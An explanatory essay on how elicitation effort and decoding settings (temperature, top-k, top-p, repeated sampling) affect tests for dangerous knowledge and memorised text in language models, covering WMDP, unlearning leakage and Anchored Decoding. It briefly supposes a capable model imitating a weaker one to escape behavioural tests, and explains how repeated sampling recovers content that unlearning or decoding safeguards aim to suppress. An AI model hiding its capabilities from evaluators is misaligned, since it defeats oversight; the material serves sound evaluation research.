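# How hard to look: elicitation effort and sampling in tests for dangerous knowledge in AI models

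## What a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge rests on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by supplying knowledge about biological or chemical weapons or by carrying out a cyberattack. Companies that build the most capable language models run these evaluations before release and publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A system card may contain an inability claim, a statement that the model lacks a given dangerous capability. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic held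 this judgment "with some uncertainty".

Some uncertainty is hard to avoid in claiming that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because a wrong answer is weaker evidence of inability than a correct answer is of ability. If a model writes out the correct answer to a question that nobody could get right by luck, the evaluator knows that it has this piece of knowledge, and later failures don't change that. If the model gets the question wrong, the evaluator learns only that this prompt, with these settings and this many tries, did not bring the answer out, and another prompt might.

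Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Under-elicitation means that a test result is lower than the model could have achieved with more or better elicitation.

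### Why tests give lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. When a model completes a task, the evaluator learns that it can do at least that much. A failure would set an upper bound only if the evaluator knew that no better elicitation exists, and there is no principled method for finding that out. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success.

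On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies tools and carries the work from one step to the next), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% described the model's performance in the first set-up. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations, likewise treats any published capability claim that does not state its elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration.

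The lower bound also has limits. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it can be expected to score similarly on further questions from that set, but it may perform much better in real attacks, which do not come from a question set.

Barnett and Thiergart make one concession for claims about misuse. An evaluator who worries about human attackers need not find the full extent of the model's capabilities. The evaluator only has to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous ones, for example by working with versions of the model that the attackers cannot get. A developer who relies on this standard is claiming that nobody with fewer means than its own testers will bring the capability out. That is weaker than claiming the model lacks the capability, and it holds only while attackers cannot get the model's weights (the numbers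 set by training). Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short even of this standard.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the lower-bound point common knowledge and adds that an evaluator cannot certify differences it cannot perceive. If a capable model exactly imitates a weaker one, no test based only on behaviour will expose it, however much effort the evaluator makes.

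Does a failed search then count for nothing? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this goes too far, and gives numbers. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at some rate $p_u$ or at a lower rate $p_s$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

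With 520 prompts, and $p_s$ set at half of $p_u$, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when $p_u$ is one in a hundred. The factor falls to about 1.3 when $p_u$ is one in a thousand, and at one in a hundred thousand the clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged. The absence of a behaviour that would be frequent is therefore good evidence, but only about its rate under one procedure. Kaur agrees that a clean result, however many prompts went into it, barely changes the odds that the model is incapable under any elicitation at all.

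### How a model produces an answer

Rates matter because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers rather than having a single answer to a question. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.

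Training fixes the scores. How to pick is up to whoever runs the model, and the rules for it are the decoding settings:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so that a prompt has one fixed answer.
- Temperature, written $T$, applies when the program draws the next token at random: it divides every score before the softmax, so that token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and a low $T$ sharpens the distribution while a high $T$ flattens it.
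- Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$, and rescales in the same way.

In a toy vocabulary, three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$. Greedy decoding always picks the first. At $T = 2$ the probabilities become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19; at $T = 0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-k with $k = 2$ removes the least likely token, as does top-p with $p = 0.8$. If the answer the evaluator is looking for begins with that least likely token, greedy decoding will never produce it, however many times the test is repeated, while plain sampling at $T = 1$ will pick that first token in one draw out of ten on average.

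In Mahran's formalization, the reply depends only on the prompt under greedy decoding, but also on a random seed under sampling. An evaluator who uses sampling is therefore measuring a probability. The per-attempt probability, written $q$, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt contains the target content. A model with a $q$ of one in a hundred for a piece of dangerous knowledge can appear to lack it in a test that draws a single answer.

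### Ignorance, refusal and under-elicitation

A failure to answer supports the claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge only if the model failed because it did not have the knowledge. A model that has the knowledge may refuse to answer, or it may try and fail because the prompt was unclear, it had too little space to reason, or too few answers were sampled.

Philosophers make a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Requiring reliable success suits dangerous knowledge less well than a skill like debugging code, since a user who can recognise the right answer needs to see it only once. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, complain that evaluators usually leave such choices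 implicit, although a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable means.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers guidelines for sorting failures. It calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to underlying capability and a little training or a software fix would remove it. Examples include ethical refusals and bugs that cut off the task instructions. "Real" failures, such as those caused by a lack of domain knowledge, have no obvious fix. METR also allows for trade-offs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks each step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes. Under the guidelines, the evaluator should fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success. The evaluator may leave real failures unfixed after making a good-faith attempt to remove them on a separate set of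 practice tasks.

METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, without experiments to confirm that its categories are valid. Its rule of thumb is that an attentive person without domain expertise can spot and correct a spurious failure in the model's behaviour. This works for refusals, because anyone can recognise most of them in a transcript. It helps less with knowledge, because a wrong answer from a model that lacks the knowledge looks the same as one from a model that would have answered correctly within the next fifty tries.

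Evaluators can at least avoid most refusals. In a small study, a person can step in whenever the model refuses, but *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that this is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Capability tests therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained without refusals. Because refusals would have lowered the scores, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for several of its tests, including red teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final version for the automated tests on novel weapons, which bear more directly on its inability claim.

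A helpful-only model is an imperfect stand-in for the released model. Anthropic's version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses its red teamers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant than in the released model. If so, removing refusals corrects one source of underestimation but may introduce a smaller one.

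### Memorised passages and hazardous knowledge

Researchers who study memorised training data test whether a model can reproduce passages from its training text, mainly out of concern for privacy and copyright. Their work, like dangerous-capability evaluation, bears on how hard an evaluator has to look. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research. On one common definition, a model has memorised a passage if it continues the passage exactly when given the opening words. With greedy decoding, this test gives a yes-or-no result. On a newer, probabilistic definition, a passage is $(n, p)$-discoverable if it appears in at least one of $n$ sampled continuations with probability $p$ or more. The change is warranted because the surveyed studies consistently find that random sampling reveals more memorised text than greedy decoding does.

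The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge. In both fields, the evaluator wants to know how likely certain content is to appear in one answer, and from that, how likely it is to appear at least once in many. If the content appears in none of ten answers, the evaluator can set only a loose upper limit on the chance per answer, which may still be above zero.

Much else does not carry over, because a memorised passage has one right wording. A computer can check for it by comparing strings. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can even calculate the chance of the exact passage without drawing any samples. (Some memorisation researchers do count near-copies, up to a chosen number of edits, but they still have an original to compare with.)

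Unlike a memorised passage, hazardous knowledge has no single original text to compare answers with. Two correct answers may share no sentence, so a rule, a person or another model has to judge whether each is right, and any of these graders can make mistakes. The probabilities of all the correct wordings also add up. If a thousand different complete answers each had a probability of one in a hundred thousand, the content would appear in one answer out of a hundred, even though each wording would be very unlikely. The model may also never have read the answer and may have to work it out from things it has read, in which case the result depends on how much reasoning the evaluator allows. A search for memorised passages would miss this kind of knowledge.

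### WMDP, a proxy test

Much research on dangerous knowledge and its removal relies on a public multiple-choice test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. That paper counts 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model), lists 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Scores from different papers may therefore not refer to quite the same test.

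The questions are called a "proxy" because they cover knowledge that leads up to, lies close to or forms part of the most dangerous information, rather than that information itself. Experts removed whatever they considered too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check, and two openly available models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This gives the proxy some support, but the check covered only two models, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

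To score a model, the evaluator shows it a question with four options and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as the next token. The evaluator draws no samples, so decoding settings don't affect the result, and the model can't reason before answering. The format of the prompt does affect the result, so Li and colleagues used a standard software package to keep it constant. Blind guessing yields 25%, so only a score clearly above that over many questions is evidence of knowledge.

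Li and colleagues say that a high WMDP score does not make a model unsafe, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. That seems right. But they also say that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, which is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound argument. This follows only if the multiple-choice format brought out whatever the model knew. For models that had gone through unlearning, they also trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input) to look for answers that the outputs did not show. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so the inference is stronger for those models than for a model with only a WMDP score.

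An average close to 25% can also hide questions that a model can still answer. After unlearning, a small model, Zephyr-7B, scored 29.3% on the biology questions, which Li and colleagues describe as nearly random. A model that knew about 6% of the answers, or nearly ninety of some 1,500, and guessed blindly on the rest would get about the same score on average. This estimate is rough because real models have partial knowledge and may favour certain letters.

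## How decoding settings change what a model says

Decoding settings don't affect a WMDP score, but they matter a great deal in a test with free-text answers. Given the same prompt, a model may never produce the target content under one setting but produce it in two out of five answers under another.

### What each setting does to the probabilities

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the probabilities themselves. A token that has probability $p_i$ at $T = 1$ gets, at any other temperature, the probability

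$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A token that is nine times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely at $T = 0.5$ and three times as likely at $T = 2$. The order of the tokens stays the same, and no token's probability falls to zero at any $T$ above zero. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Top-k and top-p do remove tokens. If $S$ is the set of tokens that survive the cut, the new probabilities are

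$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Under top-k, $S$ always holds $k$ tokens, but under top-p its size changes from step to step. It may hold only one token when that token has nearly all the probability, or hundreds when the probability is spread out.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If every token is in $S$, rescaling raises each token's probability or leaves it unchanged, so the passage is at least as likely as under plain sampling, but a single token outside $S$ makes the passage impossible. As $k$ grows from one, the passage has zero probability until $k$ reaches the rank of its lowest-ranked token. Its probability is highest at that point, then declines as $k$ grows further and more alternative tokens are allowed.

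### A two-token example

Suppose an answer consists of two tokens. The first is A, with probability 0.55, or B, with probability 0.45. The target answer begins with B. After B, the token that completes the target has probability 0.95, and the only alternative has probability 0.05.

| Setting | First token is B | Target token follows B | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | – | 0 |
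| $T = 0.2$ | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| $T = 1$, top-p 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| $T = 1$, top-p 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks A as the first token, so it never produces the target, even though plain sampling produces it about half the time. Raising the temperature helps at the first token, where the target requires the less likely option, but hurts at the second, where it requires the more likely one. The two effects balance at a temperature of about 0.9, and raising it further makes the target less likely.

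Real answers are longer, which usually favours lower temperatures. If twenty tokens follow B instead of one, each with probability 0.95 against a rival with 0.05, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.38 at $T = 0.5$, 0.16 at $T = 1$ and less than 0.01 at $T = 2$. An evaluator who raised the temperature to search harder would find this answer less often.

The last two rows show that top-p can make the target more or less likely. A value of 0.9 removes only the rival at the second step, so the target becomes slightly more likely than under plain sampling and appears in nearly half of the answers. At 0.5, token A reaches the threshold alone and B is removed, so the model can never produce the target, however many attempts are made. Even a million failed attempts at 0.5 would therefore give no information about how often the target appears at 0.9.

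### A passage behind a second-ranked token

The same thing happens in real models. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a passage from that data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so it chose a different token and the rest of the output drifted from the passage. With the correct 37th token, greedy decoding would have completed the passage, because every later token ranked first. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and $T = 1$ had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens, or about one in six attempts.

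The memorised passage was also more probable as a whole than the text produced by greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable text. A test that generates one answer with greedy decoding, the usual method at the time, would have recorded this passage as not memorised.

Hayes and colleagues give four more cases, from Wikipedia articles, in which greedy decoding missed the passage and top-k sampling found it with probabilities between 7.5% and 15%. In one of them, greedy decoding placed a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Olympics, whereas the article had 1988, and top-k sampling reproduced the article's text about once in eleven answers. Because the error is factual, this case is closer to what worries an evaluator of dangerous knowledge. A grader would mark the greedy answer wrong and might conclude that the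 model lacked the fact, although the model gave the right year a substantial probability. The five cases are illustrations and don't show how often greedy decoding fails in this way.

### Why researchers once preferred greedy decoding

Earlier work on memorised text had mostly relied on greedy decoding. As Hayes and colleagues recount, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued against random sampling in 2022, calling it "antithetical" to extracting as much training text as possible. Random sampling is meant to produce novel wording, so it should be less likely to match existing text.

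For a single attempt, greedy decoding can work better than random sampling. If the model ranks every token of a passage first, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, while random sampling may miss it. Hayes and colleagues tested a smaller Pythia model on 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mails, a public corpus that was part of its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them. For top-k sampling, they counted the examples that had at least a 10% chance of appearing in the answers drawn. With a single answer, about 1.5% of examples met that threshold at $k = 2$, but fewer than 1.3% did at $k = 40$ and $k = 80$.

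Whether random sampling hinders extraction depends on how many attempts the evaluator counts. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so repeating it gains nothing, but each sampled answer is a new chance to extract the information. In the Enron test, extraction success with larger values of $k$ started lower but rose faster as the number of answers grew, and eventually overtook both greedy decoding and $k = 2$.

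Other studies reached similar conclusions. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, one team tuned temperature, top-k and top-p together in 2023 and in some cases extracted twice as much memorised text as earlier methods. Another found in 2025 that randomised decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding. The older view was not entirely one-sided. The same survey credits Carlini and colleagues with noticing as early as 2021 that greedy decoding misses some memorised sequences because its output has little variety.

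An average over single answers can hide the effect of decoding settings. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put 400 questions to a model after unlearning, all about material it was supposed to have lost. Under greedy decoding, it leaked the answer to 19% of the questions. Under plain sampling at $T = 1$, about 20% of all answers leaked. The average barely moved because two shifts nearly cancelled out: questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of answers on average, and those that had leaked now did so in only 62.4%. Sampling still makes the model less safe against a user who can ask repeatedly, because even a one-in-ten chance of a leak adds up over many attempts, while a drop from always leaking to leaking six times in ten gives little protection.

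Decoding settings can also reverse a comparison between models. Hayes and colleagues found that, under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the Enron e-mails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of attempts they plotted. Reisizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of unlearning methods stayed the same across almost all of their settings and matched the greedy ranking. Greedy decoding may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods in some studies, but it is a poor basis for judging how much information remains in any one model.

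### Top-p and temperature compared

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested which setting matters most on three benchmarks for unlearning: TOFU, with questions about invented authors; MUSE-News, with questions about news articles; and the biology part of WMDP. They varied temperature and top-p between 0 and 1, drew 200 answers to each prompt, and estimated how much the most revealing of $k$ answers would leak, a measure they call leak@k.

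On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of answers grew, even at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 1, leakage rose clearly even at a temperature of 0.2. The pattern was similar on WMDP for a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU. On MUSE-News, raising either setting increased leakage, though top-p had the stronger effect.

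The two-token example suggests why. At a top-p of 0.2, the model can't produce the target at any temperature, because token A is always more probable than B and reaches the threshold alone, which excludes B. With top-p at 1 and a temperature of 0.2, B becomes less likely but remains possible. The low temperature also makes the rest of the target nearly certain, so the whole target still appears in about 27% of answers.

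Reisizadeh and colleagues observed the second half of this mechanism directly, by sampling 500 answers to each MUSE-News prompt and following the token probabilities in those that leaked. One question asked for the price of a driving test. After the pound sign, the first digit of the right price had a probability of only about 0.18, but by the last digit the figure had risen to about 0.86. Once sampling had got past the unlikely first token, the model completed the answer with growing confidence. (The figures for this question come from just two leaking answers, so they illustrate the pattern without measuring it.)

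The finding probably depends partly on the values tested. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, because the model always picks the first-ranked token if its probability is 0.2 or more. Raising top-p from 0.2 to 1 is therefore a more drastic change than it looks when compared with the same increase in temperature. A low temperature can also make a path too unlikely to appear in practice. If A had a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, a temperature of 0.2 would reduce B to about one in 59,000, and it would almost certainly not appear in 200 answers. It is safer for evaluators to vary both settings and to give a test with a low top-p little more weight than a greedy one.

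The effect of a cut is easiest to see when the model has to reproduce an exact passage. When Hayes and colleagues calculated the probabilities of the 10,000 Enron continuations, roughly 9,000 were impossible under top-k with $k = 40$, because at least one token fell outside the top forty. A top-p of 0.9 ruled out slightly fewer. Under plain sampling none was impossible, though many of the excluded passages were presumably so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce them. Cuts are less likely to remove knowledge that a model can word in many ways, since ruling out one wording leaves others, unless every wording depends on the same detail, such as a key name or number.

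### Models that fill in blanks

Everything so far assumes a model that writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. If there are fewer steps than blanks, it fills in several at once, choosing each independently of the others in that step. The number of steps is therefore another decoding setting that affects the output.

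In the two-token example, suppose the target's second token never follows A. That token's overall probability is then 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43. If a program fills both blanks in one step, it draws B with probability 0.45 and, independently, the right second token with probability 0.43, so the target appears in about 19% of answers. If it fills the first blank and then the second, the target appears in about 43% of answers, as before.

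Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They assume that showing the model more of the correct text never makes it less likely to fill the remaining blanks correctly. Under that assumption, if the blanks are filled in a fixed order, using finer steps never lowers the probability of reproducing a passage exactly. They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on the Enron e-mails and gave it 3,000 prompts, each leading up to an e-mail address. When the model filled all the blanks in one step, it had at least an even chance of reproducing each of 9 addresses within 10,000 attempts. When it filled one token per step, the number of such addresses rose to 179.

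Diffusion models may nonetheless leak less than conventional left-to-right ones. Luo and colleagues trained one model of each kind, both with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. On the same task, the left-to-right model reproduced 213 addresses and the diffusion model at most 16. The task may favour the left-to-right model, since it is to continue a text, which is what such a model is trained to do. The theorem and the test both concern exact passages, so the effect of extra steps on knowledge that can be worded in many ways is still unknown. Until somebody measures it, an evaluator of a diffusion model would do well to include the largest number of steps, even if the developer's product uses fewer to save time.

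### Decoding as a safeguard

If settings can keep content from appearing, a developer might use them for that purpose. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this for copyrighted text. Their method runs two models side by side. The "risky" model is capable but may have memorised protected works, and the "safe" one has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step the program combines their probabilities for the next token into

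$$p^* \propto p_{\text{safe}}^{\,w} \; p_{\text{risky}}^{\,1-w}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

The method chooses the weight $w$ that keeps the result as close as possible to the risky model while limiting its distance from the safe one. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergences of all the steps may add up to no more than a total budget $K$, so steps on which the two models agree leave more of the budget for later ones. The starting budget is smaller when the prompt itself looks memorised because the risky model assigns some of its tokens a much higher probability than the safe model does. This makes sense because He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin early in the output.

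In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, Anchored Decoding removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and the safe model, and the text remained nearly as fluent. With a 70-billion-parameter risky model and a small safe one, generation took about 10% longer.

The mathematical guarantee is looser than these results. It limits an average over all possible outputs, and a standard inequality turns it into a limit on any one passage. If the safe model gives the passage a probability of $\varepsilon$, the combined model's probability can be at most $(K + \ln 2)/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The smallest budget in the experiments comes to $K = 20$ for an output of 200 tokens. If the safe model gives a 50-token passage a probability of $e^{-100}$, or roughly one in seven per token, the combined model's probability of producing it at this budget could be as high as 0.21 on every attempt. The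 actual figure may be far lower, but the guarantee alone gives little protection against a persistent user. He and colleagues also tested a variant that limits the worst case instead of the average, which gives much stronger protection at the same budget but made the output less factual.

He and colleagues suggest that the method could also enforce safety restrictions. For dangerous knowledge, that would require a safe model that really lacks the knowledge. Someone would first have to show that it does, which raises the same difficulties as any other claim that a model can't do something.

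Anchored Decoding leaves the risky model's weights untouched and acts only while the program is choosing tokens, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the second one. They can also raise top-p if the developer kept it low in the hope that rare tokens would never appear. Such measures protect a hosted service for as long as the developer controls the decoding, but they offer no protection once the weights are public or stolen. A test with the safeguard on is therefore evidence about the service, and an evaluator has to switch the safeguard off to support a claim that the model itself lacks the knowledge.

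Users may have some control over sampling even in a hosted service. Hayes and colleagues note that people who use a model through a programming interface can often choose the sampling scheme. In that case, a test that covers only the default settings misses part of what users can do. The evaluator should cover every setting users can choose, which for a model with public weights means any setting at all. If the developer later lets users change a setting that used to be fixed, the old result no longer covers the product.

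Testing many decoding settings takes almost no extra computation when the target is an exact passage. Temperature, top-k and top-p all act on scores that the model has already computed, so an evaluator can calculate the passage's probability under dozens of settings from a single run. Free-text answers about hazardous knowledge have no fixed wording to look up, so the evaluator generally has to draw and grade new samples for each setting. Sampling at $T = 1$ without top-k or top-p cuts is a sensible first choice, since it can produce any answer that the other settings could. But other settings can produce the target more often. In the example with twenty tokens after the fork, the target came up more than twice as often at a temperature of 0.5, so an evaluator with a few hundred samples may find more by dividing them among several settings.

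## The probability that a known passage comes out

An evaluator who has the text of a passage can calculate, without sampling, how likely a model is to produce it. Researchers have mostly done this with training data such as e-mails and novels. Their results are useful for dangerous-capability testing because the researchers know the true per-attempt probability $q$ and can compare it with what an ordinary test would have found.

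### One pass over the passage

A model needs a separate pass through its network for each token it writes, since each token depends on the ones before it. If the text already exists, one pass is enough, because the model computes the next-token probabilities at every position together. The evaluator feeds in the prompt followed by the target passage and looks up the probability of each token in the passage. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model predicts each token from the correct text before it instead of from its own choices.

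For a prompt $x$ and a target with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_L$, the per-attempt probability is the product

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \Pr(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Each factor in the product is one token's probability under the chosen decoding settings. Programs usually add the logarithms of these probabilities, because the product itself can become too small for a computer to store accurately.

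Because token probabilities multiply, a long passage is improbable unless every token has a probability close to 100%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token passage that has a probability of only about 0.5% even though each token has a probability of 90%. A passage twice as long would have a probability of 0.0027%. They count a passage as extracted if $q$ is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens means a geometric mean of about 87% per token. They chose this threshold to avoid false positives, since a model rarely reaches it on text that it hasn't memorised. They add that copyright law might need a different threshold, because a passage that takes thousands of prompts to appear once may pose little practical risk.

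The calculation takes little enough compute to run on whole books. Cooper and colleagues applied it to 200 books and 14 models with public weights, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby* alone. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced an almost exact copy of the rest. An average over randomly chosen training passages could easily have hidden this memorisation.

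Teacher forcing requires access to the token probabilities. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone with a model's weights, but users of commercial services often don't.

### From one attempt to many

An attempt fails with probability $1-q$, and $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

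Hayes and colleagues used this formula to define an $(n, p)$-discoverable passage as one that has a probability of at least $p$ of coming out at least once in $n$ attempts ($n$ is written $N$ here). The older greedy test is the special case in which $n$ and $p$ both equal one.

To find how many attempts a given $p$ requires, set $1-(1-q)^N \ge p$, which means $(1-q)^N \le 1-p$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-q)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

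$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

The Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed at its 37th token had a $q$ of 0.162. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.838 \approx 16.95$, so 17 attempts are enough. If $q$ were 0.001, a 95% chance would require 2,995 attempts.

| Per-attempt probability $q$ | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
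| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.00001 | 69,315 | 299,572 |

If each attempt has a small probability $q$ of producing the passage, a user needs about $3/q$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The first success takes $1/q$ attempts on average, but a user who stops after that many has only about a 63% chance of having seen the passage.

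To check the formula against actual sampling, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages from the Wikipedia part of its training data. They estimated the chance of at least one success from these samples, and the estimate matched the value they calculated from a single pass. The agreement depends on each attempt starting afresh from the same prompt with the same settings. If a user changes the prompt after a failure, $q$ changes too.

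The formula also applies to only one prompt at a time. Using an average $q$ over many prompts usually overstates how many of them will succeed. If half of the prompts always work and half never do, the average is 0.5, and by the formula ten attempts would almost certainly succeed on any prompt, but they actually succeed on only half of them.

### How much greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding misses more in larger models. On the 10,000 Enron e-mails, it reproduced 1.3% of the passages with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling and no limit on the number of attempts, the figures rise to 9.04% and 16.07%, a gap of about 7.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger one.

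Some of those passages would take an unrealistic number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues calculated that with 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the e-mails would have at least a 90% chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output. That is about half of the maximum, though still more than three times the greedy rate. Larger models exceed their greedy rate in fewer attempts. At the same 90% threshold, Pythia 1B needs 150 attempts and Pythia 12B needs 40.

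Repetition in the training data has a similar effect. Hayes and colleagues looked for phone numbers that occurred several times in Pythia's training data and used the text before each number as the prompt. The more often a number occurred, the more sampling outperformed greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore underestimates extraction most for large models and for text repeated many times in their training data. Today's leading models are much larger than 12 billion parameters, but these experiments don't show whether the gap keeps growing at that scale.

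Greedy decoding can also overstate leakage when attempts are few. Sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes about 17 attempts to match greedy decoding if each passage counted must have at least a 50% chance of appearing, and about 169 if the chance must be at least 99.9%. A service that strictly limits attempts may therefore leak less than a greedy test suggests.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a model, given enough attempts, might also produce passages it had never read, using 10,000 spam e-mails that were not in the training data. Only 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with the 4.4% for Enron. Nearly all of the extracted Enron text therefore appears to be memorised.

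### Too many close variants to count

So far, one misplaced comma would turn a success into a failure. But someone who wants the content of a passage gets almost as much from a copy with a different comma. Near-verbatim extraction therefore counts every continuation within a small distance of the target. If $d(v, z)$ is the distance between a continuation $v$ and the target $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed, the probability becomes

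$$q_\varepsilon = \sum_{v:\, d(v,z) \le \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid x).$$

A common choice for $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other.

For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sum includes more than $10^{12}$ variants with at most two replaced tokens, and insertions and deletions add more. Most variants are nonsense with almost no probability, but it is impossible to run every one through the model to find the few that matter.

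The evaluator can instead draw samples and count the close matches. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate how many samples this takes. If $q_\varepsilon$ is 0.01, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing one match, but one match provides little information about the rate. If $q_\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, which would contain 100 matches on average, with a typical random error of 10%. For all 27,000 windows of *The Great Gatsby*, the evaluator would need 2.7 billion samples.

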